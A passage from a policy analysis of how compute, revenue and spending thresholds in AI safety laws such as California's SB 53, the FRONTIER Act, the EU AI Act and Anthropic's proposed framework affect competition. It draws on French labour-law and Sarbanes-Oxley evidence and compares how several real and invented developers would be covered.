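| Yearly growth in revenue | Time to recover a $10 million yearly cost | Time to recover a $100 million yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 200% (revenue triples) | 1 month | 8 months |
| 50% | 3 months | 1.7 years |
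| 20% | 6 months | 3.8 years |
| 5% | 2 years | 14 years |

A firm that triples its revenue each year has almost no reason to stop at $499 million. It would give up about $1 billion in sales and $200 million in profit over the next year to avoid duties that cost $10 million. A firm growing at 5% would gain only $5 million in profit in its first year above the threshold, which is less than the duties cost. If its managers look only a year ahead, they will prefer to stay below the threshold.

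The cliff matters even less to fast-growing developers because SB 53 applies its revenue threshold to the previous calendar year. A developer that earned $300 million in 2027, $900 million in 2028 and $2.7 billion in 2029 would take on the heavier duties in 2029, when $10 million would be about 0.4% of its revenue.

A developer that threatens the incumbents is likely to be growing quickly, so the cliff in a law like SB 53 is a bigger problem for slower firms, such as a laboratory with a steady business in one language or industry. If the cliff kept such a firm from growing, competition would still suffer, but probably not at the frontier.

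The result is sensitive to the margin, m. With a margin of 5% instead of 20%, the firm needs $200 million in extra revenue to recover the same cost. Many developers lose money overall, so for them m should be the profit on an additional dollar of sales. That profit can be low when every answer from a model uses expensive computing power.

When the revenue threshold is low, the cost of crossing it is also larger relative to a firm's revenue. The FRONTIER Act's large tier begins at average revenue of about $17 million a year for a developer that also passes the spending test. With the same $10 million cost and 20% margin, that developer would need to quadruple its revenue to earn as much profit as it did just below the threshold, which would take about 15 months even if revenue tripled every year. Its investors might reasonably ask it to delay a product launch to stay below the threshold.

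### Staying small, splitting up or selling

The crudest way for a firm to stay below a revenue threshold is to refuse customers, but it could also postpone a launch or move the start of a large contract from December to January. Staying below a compute threshold can be less disruptive. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, a developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 could trim it by 5% and would probably lose very little performance. A developer planning 3 × 10^26 would have to cut its run by two-thirds, which would defeat the purpose of training a larger model.

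Splitting the company is difficult because the American rules count the revenue of affiliates. The owner would have to give up control of one half, which is a large sacrifice to save $10 million a year.

Selling to an incumbent doesn't avoid the duties either, since the buyer is subject to them too. But the buyer already has a framework, evaluators and an auditor, and can extend them to the acquired firm at little extra cost. If that saves the full $10 million a year, the firm is worth about $67 million more to an incumbent than to an independent owner, at the 15% discount rate used earlier. For a firm valued at $2.5 billion, or five times its sales, the difference is under 3%. That could decide a close case, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for a sale.

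### France's rules for firms with 50 employees

The best-known evidence on how firms respond to size thresholds comes from French labour law. A firm with 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. France has an unusually large number of firms just below this size. This pattern, called bunching, is a sign that firms are avoiding the threshold.

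Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate how costly the rules must be to produce this pattern, and found the cost equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. In a 2013 version based on fewer years, they put the loss to the economy below 1% of GDP if wages could adjust and above 5% if wages could not fall.

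In the 2013 version, Garicano and colleagues also concluded that small firms gained the most, workers lost the most, and large firms lost less than workers did. This counts against the theory that a sharp threshold protects incumbents. Large French firms faced fewer rivals of their own size, but they also had to bear the duties and were worse off overall.

That model took each firm's technology as given. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) instead models firms that choose how much to innovate. A firm grows by inventing a better version of a product and taking that market from the firm that held it. If a threshold discourages a firm from inventing, the existing producer keeps its market longer. This is the clearest account of how a threshold could protect established firms from competition.

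Aghion and colleagues tested the model on 182,347 French firms that started with 10 to 100 employees, using patents filed from 1994 to 2007. The share of firms with a patent rose almost in a straight line with employment, but dropped among firms with just under 50 employees. They call this dip an "innovation valley".

Firms near a threshold might differ from others for unrelated reasons, so the researchers also looked at how manufacturers responded to new demand abroad. When a country started importing more of a product, French firms that already sold it there had a larger market. On average, a 10% larger market increased a firm's patents by about 1.1%. The response was much weaker among firms with 45 to 49 employees, which suggests they were passing up chances to grow.

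According to Aghion and colleagues, the rules reduced innovation across the economy by about 5.7%, enough to lower yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss came from firms innovating less once they reached a certain size, and a small part came from fewer new firms entering the market. The rules reduced patents for incremental improvements but had no measurable effect on radical patents, whether these were identified by later citations or by the novelty of the patent's text. A firm that expects a great success will cross the threshold anyway, and has good reason to aim well beyond it.

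There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect in AI. First, part of the French burden grows with payroll, so it continues to weigh on a firm as it gets larger, whereas the cost of a safety framework shrinks as a share of sales as a developer grows. Second, a new model that wins hundreds of millions of dollars in business is more like a radical innovation than an incremental one. The French results are a better guide to what might happen to a developer that improves an existing product by a few percent a year.

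### The $75 million line in American securities law

American securities law is a closer comparison because its duties, like those in SB 53, consist largely of documents and outside checks. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. An outside auditor must then attest to that assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed these duties for companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's check.

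The duties were costly at first. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies on either side of the float threshold and found that compliance reduced the market value of small firms. Companies could have manipulated their float to escape the rule, which would have distorted the comparison, so Iliev predicted each company's 2004 float from its 2002 float, before the exemption existed. Dharmapala (2023) notes in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* that Iliev's sample had 301 firms.

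Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, studied what exempt companies did to keep their status. They compared exempt companies with slightly larger ones that had to comply, before the Act and from 2003 to 2005. Relative to the larger companies, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely to have a float under $75 million a year later. Those closest to the line, with a float of at least $45 million, reduced investment by 3.3% of their assets relative to smaller exempt companies. They also paid out cash to shareholders more often, and outsiders held about 4% fewer of their shares.

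Some of the tactics involved only timing. The SEC measured a company's float once a year, on the last business day of its second fiscal quarter. In a small sample of press releases, Gao and colleagues found that exempt companies published more bad news in that quarter, which would have pushed their share prices down before the measurement. The researchers could not tell whether managers were saving shareholders money or protecting themselves from scrutiny. An AI developer might likewise stay below a threshold because its executives dislike outside evaluators, even if complying would cost little.

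*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) found bunching below three float thresholds, at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million, but only in years when the rules applied. The paper uses this bunching to estimate the cost of the rules. A company whose float would otherwise be above a threshold will shrink if shrinking costs less than complying. For the largest company that still shrinks, the two costs are equal. In the AI example above, this would be the firm that could have earned $550 million but stays at $500 million.

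This method gave a present value for the rules' costs of 4.1% of the median public company's market value. Columbia Business School reported later figures of 1.2% to 1.8% for companies near the thresholds. Ewens told the school that companies would not manipulate their float forever, because they want to grow and would eventually cross the threshold.

Unlike Gao and colleagues, Ewens and colleagues found that companies below the thresholds replaced equity with debt and did not cut investment. The results may differ because Gao and colleagues studied the first years of the Act, when auditors were scarce and companies were still learning what it required. The difference matters because a company that borrows more to shrink its float is still competing as hard as before. There is stronger evidence that companies adjusted their reported size than that they held back their real growth.

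Dharmapala found that companies made only modest adjustments even to their reported size. He collected public float figures from company filings for 1993 to 2015 and estimated how many companies would have been just below $75 million without the rule. From 2003 onwards, he expected 1,121 observations between $66 million and $75 million and found 151 more, an excess of about 13%. Nearly all of this bunching came before 2010. The bunching could be small because manipulation is expensive rather than because compliance is cheap, but Dharmapala doubted this, since other research suggested that companies could manage their float without prohibitive cost.

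The bunching faded just as the exemption became permanent, even though permanence should have made the exemption more valuable. A plausible reason is that compliance became cheaper. Regulators simplified the auditing standard in 2007, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2013 that the cost of the auditor's check had fallen for companies of all sizes. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption, and then levelled off. The sample of 96 companies was too small to represent the whole market.

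The same research contains some evidence in favour of exemptions. Ewens and colleagues used their estimates to predict how often 21,066 companies backed by venture capital would have gone public under different rules. They estimated that removing the Sarbanes-Oxley costs would have raised the yearly chance only from 0.95% to 0.96%, because many of the companies were small enough to be exempt. The threshold distorted the behaviour of companies near it, but it also kept the Act from deterring many small companies from going public.

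### The dispute over SB 53

Neil Chilson applied the cliff argument to SB 53 in *More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control, while the legislature was still considering the bill. He argued that imposing different costs on firms engaged in the same activity distorts markets, and that cliffs can reduce the number of firms that grow to compete with incumbents. His example of a cliff was the French threshold.

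Chilson also objected that the $500 million test counts revenue from outside AI. By his figures, about 9,100 American companies had sales above that in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Such a company would have no exempt period in which to grow. He expected little practical effect, since nearly all these companies would find it cheaper to license a model than to train one.

Chilson was more troubled by the exemption's logic. If a model trained with 10^26 operations is dangerous, he argued, it is no safer because a start-up with little revenue trained it. Yet he granted that the revenue test may keep SB 53 from shielding the largest developers, and that newcomers might be more willing to attempt very large training runs because of it. He advised firms to plan for the exemption to narrow or disappear. Planning this way would weaken any incentive to stay small.

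*What is California's AI safety law?*, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes a similar worry among observers. Companies might keep their training runs just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to keep revenue below $500 million. Brookings treats this as a risk of the design and doesn't name a developer that has done either. Chilson doesn't name one either, and he wrote before such a law existed.

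Even if developers were avoiding the threshold, the methods used in France and by the securities researchers could not detect it, because they need hundreds or thousands of firms near a threshold. Brookings estimates that only five to eight companies fall under SB 53. In the illustrative example, only a firm that would otherwise earn between $500 million and $550 million has a reason to hold back, and in most years there may be no frontier developer in that range. Evidence would have to come from a particular company, for instance from internal emails about delaying a training run.

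### Tiers, grace periods and averages

A legislature can reduce the jump in cost at the threshold by dividing the duties into tiers, as the FRONTIER Act does. Suppose half of the $10 million cost begins at $500 million in revenue and the other half at $1 billion. With a 20% margin, a firm needs $25 million in extra sales to recover the added cost at each threshold. A firm growing at 5% a year adds that much in one year at the first threshold and in about six months at the second, compared with the two years it needs to recover the full cost at a single threshold. The drawback is that firms have a reason to stay below two thresholds instead of one.

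Grace periods also help, but a short one helps fast-growing firms most, and they need it least. In the 90 days that the FRONTIER Act allows, a firm that triples its revenue every year grows by about 31% and passes through the whole costly range before it pays anything. A firm growing at 5% a year grows by only 1.2% in that time, and would need a grace period of about two years to get through the range before paying.

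Securities law is more generous. GAO says that a newly listed company with less than $1.235 billion in yearly revenue can skip the auditor's check for up to five years. Since 2020, the SEC has also exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue and a public float of up to $700 million. It intended this exemption for businesses such as biotechnology firms, which can be worth a great deal for years before they sell anything. Young AI laboratories often have similar finances.

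Averaging sales over several years reduces the effect of unusual or manipulated figures. If a developer's sales are $100 million, $300 million and $900 million in three successive years, its average is $433 million, still below a $500 million threshold. Moving one contract from December to January barely changes a three-year total. But averaging delays the jump in obligations at the threshold without making it smaller, and a slow-growing firm will face the same decision about a year later.

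In May 2026, the SEC proposed several of these remedies together for its highest category of company. As described in *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, a company would enter the category only after its float had been at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and it had filed public reports for at least 60 months. The SEC would calculate the float from the average share price over ten trading days, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from well-timed bad news.

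Revenue is already harder to manipulate than public float, as Ewens and colleagues observed when choosing which thresholds to study. A two-year test like the SEC's would still help an AI developer that has one exceptional year, perhaps because of a single government contract. But it would also leave large developers with only the lighter duties for longer. If a firm's revenue triples every year, a two-year delay could leave models with hundreds of millions of users outside the framework requirement, so legislators may prefer to give extra time only to slow-growing firms.

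The effect of a threshold on growing firms depends on how much compliance costs. A developer that can pay for frontier training is unlikely to change its plans to avoid a $10 million bill. But a licensing regime that cost $100 million a year would take the entire profit of a firm with revenue just above $500 million and a 20% margin, and the firm would have to double its sales to earn that profit back. Tiers and long grace periods would then matter much more to whether an independent challenger kept growing.

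## Whether compute, revenue and spending pick out the right firms

An exemption helps competition only if it covers the firms that might challenge the incumbents. A legislature can't simply exempt "potential challengers", so it relies on figures a company can look up, such as the computing power used to train its largest model, its revenue or its research budget.

Regulators need these figures to estimate both how dangerous a developer's models might be and how easily the developer can pay for compliance. Compute is a better measure of the danger, revenue is a better measure of the ability to pay, and research spending gives some indication of both. Google is high on both counts because it has powerful models and plenty of money. But a developer can be high on one and not the other, such as a laboratory with a powerful model and no customers, or a bank with huge revenue and a modest model.

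### What a compute threshold measures

Compute is easy to measure and verify, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. A start-up therefore knows in advance whether its next model will bring new duties. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* sets out these advantages and the main weakness, which is that compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, and capabilities are themselves a proxy for risk. Using compute to separate large firms from small ones also assumes that only large firms train large models.

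Guido Appenzeller and Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reject that assumption in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (2025). They argue that AI differs from construction, where an expensive building almost always has a large developer behind it. A small AI team may have to train a costly model before it can compete at all, and investors give it large sums to do so. A threshold based on compute or training cost would then put the team under the same rules as an established company because it had tried to catch up with one. The argument can be judged on its merits, though Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups and would gain from a threshold that exempts them.

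If a chip sustains 10^15 operations a second and rents for $4 an hour, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $11 million, one of 10^26 costs about $110 million, and one of 10^27 costs about $1.1 billion. Many venture-backed companies could afford the first, and a few could afford the second. On its own, a threshold of 10^25 is therefore a poor way to tell a large company from a small one, and 10^26 is better but far from perfect.

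The problem is smaller under the American laws, because the heaviest duties in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also depend on revenue or spending. Appenzeller and Perault wrote in May 2025, before California adopted its combined threshold. Their objection applies more strongly to the EU AI Act, which presumes from compute alone that a model poses systemic risk.

### How developers can get more from less compute

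A compute threshold can also miss capable models. In distillation, a developer collects answers from a large "teacher" model and trains a smaller model on them. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that distillation can reduce the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. With a tenfold reduction, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could match one trained without distillation using 2 × 10^26. The distilled model would be above the European threshold but below California's.

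A regulator could add the teacher's compute to the smaller model's total, but this would hurt the firms that an exemption is meant to help. Distillation is one of the cheapest ways for a newcomer to build a good model. Appenzeller and Perault point out that a threshold counting everyone's costs could lead to newcomers being regulated because they used a technique that lowers barriers to entry. A start-up might also be unable to find out how much compute the teacher used.

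The paper's example is a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on reasoning produced by one of DeepSeek's own models. The paper puts the cost of the final training step at under $1,000. The research that produced the reasoning probably cost millions, and including all the research and development behind both companies' models would bring the total close to $1 billion. The cost of this one model varies by a factor of about a million, depending on what a regulator counts.

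Developers can also improve a model's answers by increasing inference compute, the computing a model uses each time it responds. The model might write a long chain of reasoning, or attempt a problem many times and choose the best result. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that raising inference compute 100 to 1,000 times above its most efficient level can usually replace about 99% of the training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then perform like one trained with 10^26, yet fall below both the European and Californian thresholds.

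If an ordinary answer costs one cent, the improved answer costs between $1 and $10. Few customers would pay that for routine work, but someone who needs only a handful of answers about a weapon could easily afford it. Inference therefore reduces a compute threshold's accuracy as a measure of danger more than its accuracy as a measure of commercial strength. The estimates are uncertain, since Pistillo and Villalobos drew them from experiments that other researchers had designed for different purposes.

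### Firms that modify someone else's model

Most AI start-ups fine-tune an existing large model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, rather than training one from scratch. If a law counted the original developer's compute toward a start-up's total, a company with ten employees could qualify as a frontier developer after a few hours of fine-tuning.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the developer of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original model poses systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations instead. A company modifying a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would have to use more than 10^25 to cross the threshold, which would cost about $11 million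 at the price assumed above. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that compute.

California's vetoed SB 1047 set a fixed threshold, covering a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos would begin counting earlier, once fine-tuning exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they found that performance improved by around 2%, a statistically significant amount, at about that point. Any of these rules would leave out nearly every small company that adapts a model for its own customers.

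SB 53 probably doesn't cover a small company that fine-tunes a large model, because the law's definition of a frontier developer depends partly on the developer's own computing power. Anthropic's framework doesn't address this. It covers companies that "develop AI models requiring more than" 10^25 operations, and it is unclear whether fine-tuning a model of that size counts as developing it.

### Revenue

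A revenue threshold avoids most of these technical problems. Companies already track their revenue, and distilling a model doesn't change the previous year's figure. Revenue also usually shows that a company has customers and can pay lawyers and auditors, which is why Appenzeller and Perault prefer it.

They concede that a threshold could be too low. Colorado considered one at $5 million, which many young companies would pass while still losing money. But the high thresholds they mention have the opposite problem. They thought a Texas legislator's proposed threshold of $100 billion in revenue would probably still separate start-ups from larger providers. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026). That is about $67 billion a year, so the Texas threshold would have exempted one of the world's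 leading AI developers.

California settled on a much lower revenue threshold, though the legislature raised it from $100 million to $500 million before passing SB 53. The increase helped mid-sized developers but made no difference to laboratories that sell almost nothing. Such a laboratory can raise several billion dollars, hire well-known researchers and train a model as large as the leaders' while its revenue stays near zero. Exempting these challengers through a revenue test is good for competition, but the exempt group can then include some of the best-funded AI developers in the world.

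A test based on all of a company's revenue has the opposite problem with large firms from other industries, such as the supermarket chain mentioned earlier, which SB 53 would not exempt. This is reasonable if the exemption is meant to protect firms that can't pay, but less so if it is meant to encourage entry, since a rich company from another industry may be better placed than a start-up to challenge the incumbents.

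Anthropic's framework counts only revenue derived from AI, so a supermarket's grocery sales would not count, but AI revenue can be hard to separate from other revenue. If a search engine uses AI to choose advertisements, someone has to decide how much of its advertising revenue comes from AI. The same question arises about the cloud revenue of a company that gives its model away to attract cloud customers. This matters less for the largest companies, because they would meet the framework's separate spending test anyway.

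### Spending

A spending threshold covers a well-funded laboratory that has no customers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, published an argument that a law on frontier AI should depend mainly on the company rather than on the features of each model, with yearly spending on AI research or compute as a possible trigger. Spending is also harder to reduce through clever engineering, because a developer that trains less and experiments more still has to pay for the experiments.

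The disadvantage of a spending threshold is that a large research budget may be the clearest sign of a serious challenger. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that money, rather than the number of engineers, now limits what an AI company can build. According to 凤凰网's *知名风投a16z：过去75年的“创新方法论”，AI已经彻底改写* (2026), he thinks a team of 20 can put $1 billion to good use. In another conversation, reported in 董's *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建，基础设施设计将“推倒重来”*, he put the cost of training a frontier model at $3 billion to $5 billion. If he is right, every independent laboratory that reaches the frontier will pass a $1 billion spending threshold, some before they have a compliance department.

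If compliance costs $10 million a year, as assumed earlier, it would add about 1% to a $1 billion research budget and 3% to a budget at the FRONTIER Act's lower spending threshold. Neither increase is likely to stop a laboratory with that much capital.

Spending thresholds can miss efficient developers. The Chinese company Z.ai spent $216 million on computing for research and development over a year in 2024 and 2025. Even with salaries and other costs, its total spending was probably far below $1 billion. A company that matches the leaders on a small budget is a strong competitor and may have equally dangerous models.

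Whether a firm is covered can also depend on how spending is defined. If a laboratory buys $1.5 billion of chips that last five years, it spends all the cash in the first year, but its accounts may record a cost of $300 million a year for five years. It would pass Anthropic's threshold if spending means cash paid, but not if it means the cost recorded in the accounts, and the framework doesn't specify which to use. Free computing from an investor raises a similar problem, since the start-up uses it without paying for it.

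### Combined thresholds and affiliates

A legislature can make up for one measure's errors by adding another. Joining the two tests with "and" covers fewer developers, while "or" covers more. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes both approaches in drafts of SB 1047. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or expected to perform about as well as such a model would have in 2024. The final version dropped the performance alternative and required that the training compute also cost more than $100 million.

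Lawmakers who worry most about danger will prefer the first version, because it would have included efficient models that a compute threshold misses. Those who worry most about small firms will prefer the second, because it would have excluded models that became cheap to train as chips improved.

The affiliate rules in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the money of a developer's affiliates along with its own. Without these rules, a large corporation could keep the exemption by putting its AI research in a subsidiary with no sales. Counting affiliates is sensible when a parent company can lend its subsidiary lawyers and pay its fines.

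Control is a matter of degree, though, while the law treats a company as either controlled or not. If a start-up gets most of its money and computing from a large corporation but remains independent, its figures are counted separately, even if the two work together as closely as a parent and its subsidiary. Venture capital funds usually hold minority stakes, so their start-ups should seldom count as affiliates of one another. But if a fund controlled both an AI laboratory and a hospital chain with $600 million in revenue, the chain's revenue could make the laboratory a large frontier developer under SB 53.

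Anthropic's framework does not mention affiliates. A bill based on it would need a rule on affiliates, or a corporation could avoid the revenue and spending tests by splitting its AI business among several companies.

### Eight developers under four schemes

Eight examples show how these choices work together. Anthropic and Google are real, and the other six are invented, each with round numbers chosen to represent a different kind of developer. The figures are yearly unless the table gives another period, and they stay the same for three years. All eight developers offer their models in both the United States and Europe.

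| Developer | Compute for its largest model | Revenue | AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Around 10^27 | $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Almost $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure |
| Google, with its parent Alphabet | Around 10^27 | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Tens of billions of dollars |
| Laboratory with almost no sales | 2 × 10^26 | $5 million | $2 billion |
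| Mid-sized European developer | 6 × 10^25 | $400 million | $600 million |
| Chinese open-weight developer | 1.5 × 10^26 | $300 million | $700 million |
| Supermarket chain | 1.2 × 10^26 | $40 billion, none from AI | $300 million |
| Start-up controlled by a telecoms group | 1.2 × 10^26 | $2 million; group, $30 billion | $400 million; group, $4 billion |
| Start-up that fine-tunes the Chinese model | 10^23 of its own | $8 million | $15 million |

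An open-weight developer publishes its model's parameters so that anyone can download and run it. The compute figure for the two leaders is the rough level that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, gives for leading frontier models. The next table shows the duties each developer would have. "Full" means a scheme's heaviest duties, and "lighter" means the duties of a developer that exceeds only the compute threshold.

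| Developer | SB 53 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (July version) | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full | Full | Very large tier | Full |
| Google | Full | Full | Very large tier | Full |
| Laboratory with almost no sales | Lighter | Full | Lighter | Full |
| Mid-sized European developer | None | Full | None | None |
| Chinese open-weight developer | Lighter | Full | Large tier | None |
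| Supermarket chain | Full | Full | Lighter | None |
| Start-up controlled by a telecoms group | Full | Full | Very large tier | Full if the group's figures count, otherwise none |
| Start-up that fine-tunes the Chinese model | Probably none | None as a model developer | Probably none | None |

The schemes agree on the two leaders and the small fine-tuner but differ on all five developers in between, which matter most for competition. No scheme is consistently easier on challengers than the others. Anthropic's framework would exempt the Chinese developer but impose its heaviest duties on the laboratory with almost no sales, while the FRONTIER Act would do nearly the reverse.

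Some results depend on small differences in spending. The supermarket chain spends $900 million on AI over three years, and another $34 million a year would take it past the $1 billion needed for the FRONTIER Act's large tier. The start-up owned by the telecoms group has only $2 million in sales but would be in the same tier as Google. This is less harsh than it seems, because the group could pay for the compliance out of a few hours' revenue.

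The EU column is the strictest because the EU test does not depend on revenue or spending. Having few staff or customers would not help a developer rebut the presumption of systemic risk. Open weights would not help the Chinese developer much either, because Article 53's exemptions for open-source developers do not cover models with systemic risk.

The table shows what the rules say, but not whether regulators can enforce them. A company in China that publishes its model online may have no office or bank account in California. If regulators can't collect a fine from it, the duties give it an advantage over American developers of the same size, whatever the thresholds are.

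### David Sacks's objection to the 10^25 threshold

This choice of measures was central to a dispute over a leaked bill in October 2026. Anthropic had given some congressional offices a draft law on frontier AI, and *Politico* published it on 16 October. The next day, Sacks wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that, as written, the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

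Sacks repeated the criticism on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of the level of the leading models, so the rules would impose costs on smaller firms and independent developers that larger companies could absorb more easily. He does not mention a revenue or spending condition in either account.

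Sacks is right about the compute. A threshold of 10^25 operations alone would cover seven of the eight developers in the table, including the mid-sized European company, as the EU column shows. The final training run needed to reach it costs around $11 million, so many more start-ups could do so.

But Anthropic's June framework has a second test, based on AI revenue or research spending. Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the leaked draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The draft therefore probably contains the second test too, although details can change when a proposal is turned into a bill.

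If it does, the bill would cover only three of the eight for certain: Anthropic, Google and the laboratory that spends $2 billion a year. Whether it covered the start-up controlled by the telecoms group would depend on the affiliate rule. 虎嗅网 applied the framework's test to the current industry and found that only five companies met it: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. That count may be slightly low, because it omits Microsoft, which Anthropic named as a frontier laboratory when it endorsed SB 53. Even ten companies would be a small fraction of those in Silicon Valley.

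The spending test also makes it less important where the compute threshold is set than Sacks suggests. Any developer that spends $1 billion a year on building its own general-purpose models could pay for about 90 training runs of 10^25 operations, or about nine of 10^26, so it will usually exceed either threshold. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would therefore do little for well-funded laboratories, and start-ups below both the revenue and spending thresholds would be exempt in either case.

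His objection is stronger for companies that sell AI products but train fairly small models. Suppose the maker of a popular coding assistant earns $600 million a year, mostly by reselling access to other companies' models, and has trained one model of its own with 2 × 10^25 operations. It would have full duties under Anthropic's framework and none under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. If fine-tuning a downloaded model counts as developing it, the company might be covered without any large training run. A threshold of 10^26 operations and a clear rule on fine-tuning would deal with most such cases.

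Sacks's use of "eventually" makes his claim harder to test, because more companies may pass the dollar thresholds as the industry grows, even if very few do now. For the near future, the revenue-or-spending condition addresses most of his objection, if it is in the bill. Hashim (2026), by contrast, criticized the bill as too weak, arguing in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it would make dangerous models harder to block than the FRONTIER Act would.

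### Whether a small developer's model is less dangerous

Neil Chilson objected to SB 53 on the grounds that a dangerous model is no safer because a start-up trained it. His objection applies to every threshold based on money, since a model's ability to help someone design a pathogen doesn't depend on its developer's finances. A small developer may even be more dangerous if it has fewer people testing its models and weaker protection against theft.

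When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that start-ups and smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models. That is true of start-ups in general, but it is much less convincing for a company that has already trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, because exceeding the law's compute threshold makes it an exception. Anthropic also warned that this threshold might miss some powerful models.

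A better answer is that a small developer usually has fewer users, which limits how much harm its model can do. But when a model's weights are open, the developer's sales are a poor guide to how widely the model has spread. The Chinese developer in the table trained its model with more than 10^26 operations and lets anyone download it, yet Anthropic's framework would place no duties on the company.

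Anthropic's framework suggests that a threshold based directly on capabilities may make sense as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it is above such a threshold. The Future Society's estimates put the cost of evaluating a model trained with 10^24 operations at more than €460,000, which a start-up might have to pay just to learn that it was exempt. Capabilities are also hard to predict before training, so founders and investors would have less warning of the duties than they get from a compute threshold.

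Regulators could limit this cost by using a compute threshold as a first filter and testing only the models above it, perhaps with public money. The EU's presumption works partly like this, but the developer has to produce the evidence about its model.

Legislatures can also divide the duties by cost. A duty to report serious incidents costs little if none occur, so even a developer with little money can accept it, while a yearly audit or a resident evaluator can wait until the developer has more. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both divide duties this way for developers above 10^26 operations, but Anthropic's framework does not.

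## How duties reach firms that are formally exempt

A coverage threshold limits only what the state can demand. A bank that buys software from an exempt start-up can still ask for the safety documents the law requires of Google, as can an investor or insurer. Anticipatory compliance means following a rule while exempt from it, either because the firm expects the law to cover it later or because someone else demands it. If this is common and expensive, an exemption protects small firms less than its wording suggests.

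Large companies questioned their suppliers about security and privacy long before California passed SB 53, so not every such request results from AI safety law. The law adds to a start-up's costs only if it leads someone to ask for more than they otherwise would, and most of the evidence can't show whether it did.

### Building compliance early

Founders choose to take on the earliest costs, sometimes years before any law applies to them. Soon after SB 53 passed, the law firm Mintz told founders that the law probably didn't cover them but could still affect their business. Mintz's *California's SB 53 and Emerging AI Regulation* predicts that investors and partners will ask for proof of readiness earlier than they used to, and that parts of SB 53 will appear in procurement checklists and in due diligence for a financing or sale. The legal newsletter Law4Startups suggests adopting "light-touch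 safety practices" before they become mandatory.

This is advice and prediction, and Mintz sells the kind of legal work it recommends. Its summary also says SB 53 applies mostly to developers that train with 10^26 operations "or" earn over $500 million a year, but the heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both thresholds. A company with large sales but no frontier model could be misled into preparing for duties the statute doesn't impose.

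Preparing early makes financial sense if adding the same controls later would cost much more. Suppose a control costs B now and k × B later, and the law reaches the firm in T years with probability p. If investors discount future costs at a yearly rate r, and the control costs nothing to maintain, the firm should build it now if:

k > (1 + r)^T / p

At the 15% discount rate used earlier, a firm with a 50% chance of being covered in two years should build a control now only if waiting would make it at least 2.6 times as expensive. For a firm with a 5% chance of being covered in five years, waiting would have to make it 40 times as expensive. Few controls meet that test, but records are an exception, because a log of what testers found costs little to keep and may be impossible to reconstruct. A start-up that follows this reasoning would keep good records now and wait to hire an auditor.

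An investor's demand is harder to refuse, because the founder may lose the money immediately. Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, says the average seed-stage company has about $55,000 a month for all its expenses. A $20,000 legal review would use up 11 days of that budget. An external evaluation, which The Future Society estimates would cost €101,000, would use up about two months of it, although few companies at this stage train a model large enough to need one.

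No published survey seems to measure how many exempt AI start-ups follow SB 53 voluntarily. The nearest figure is from a 2025 U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey, in which 65% of small business owners worried about compliance and litigation costs from differing state laws on privacy, AI and technology. According to CIO Dive, that was 14 percentage points more than in 2024. The question covered much more than frontier AI, and it measured worry rather than spending.

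### Customers and government buyers

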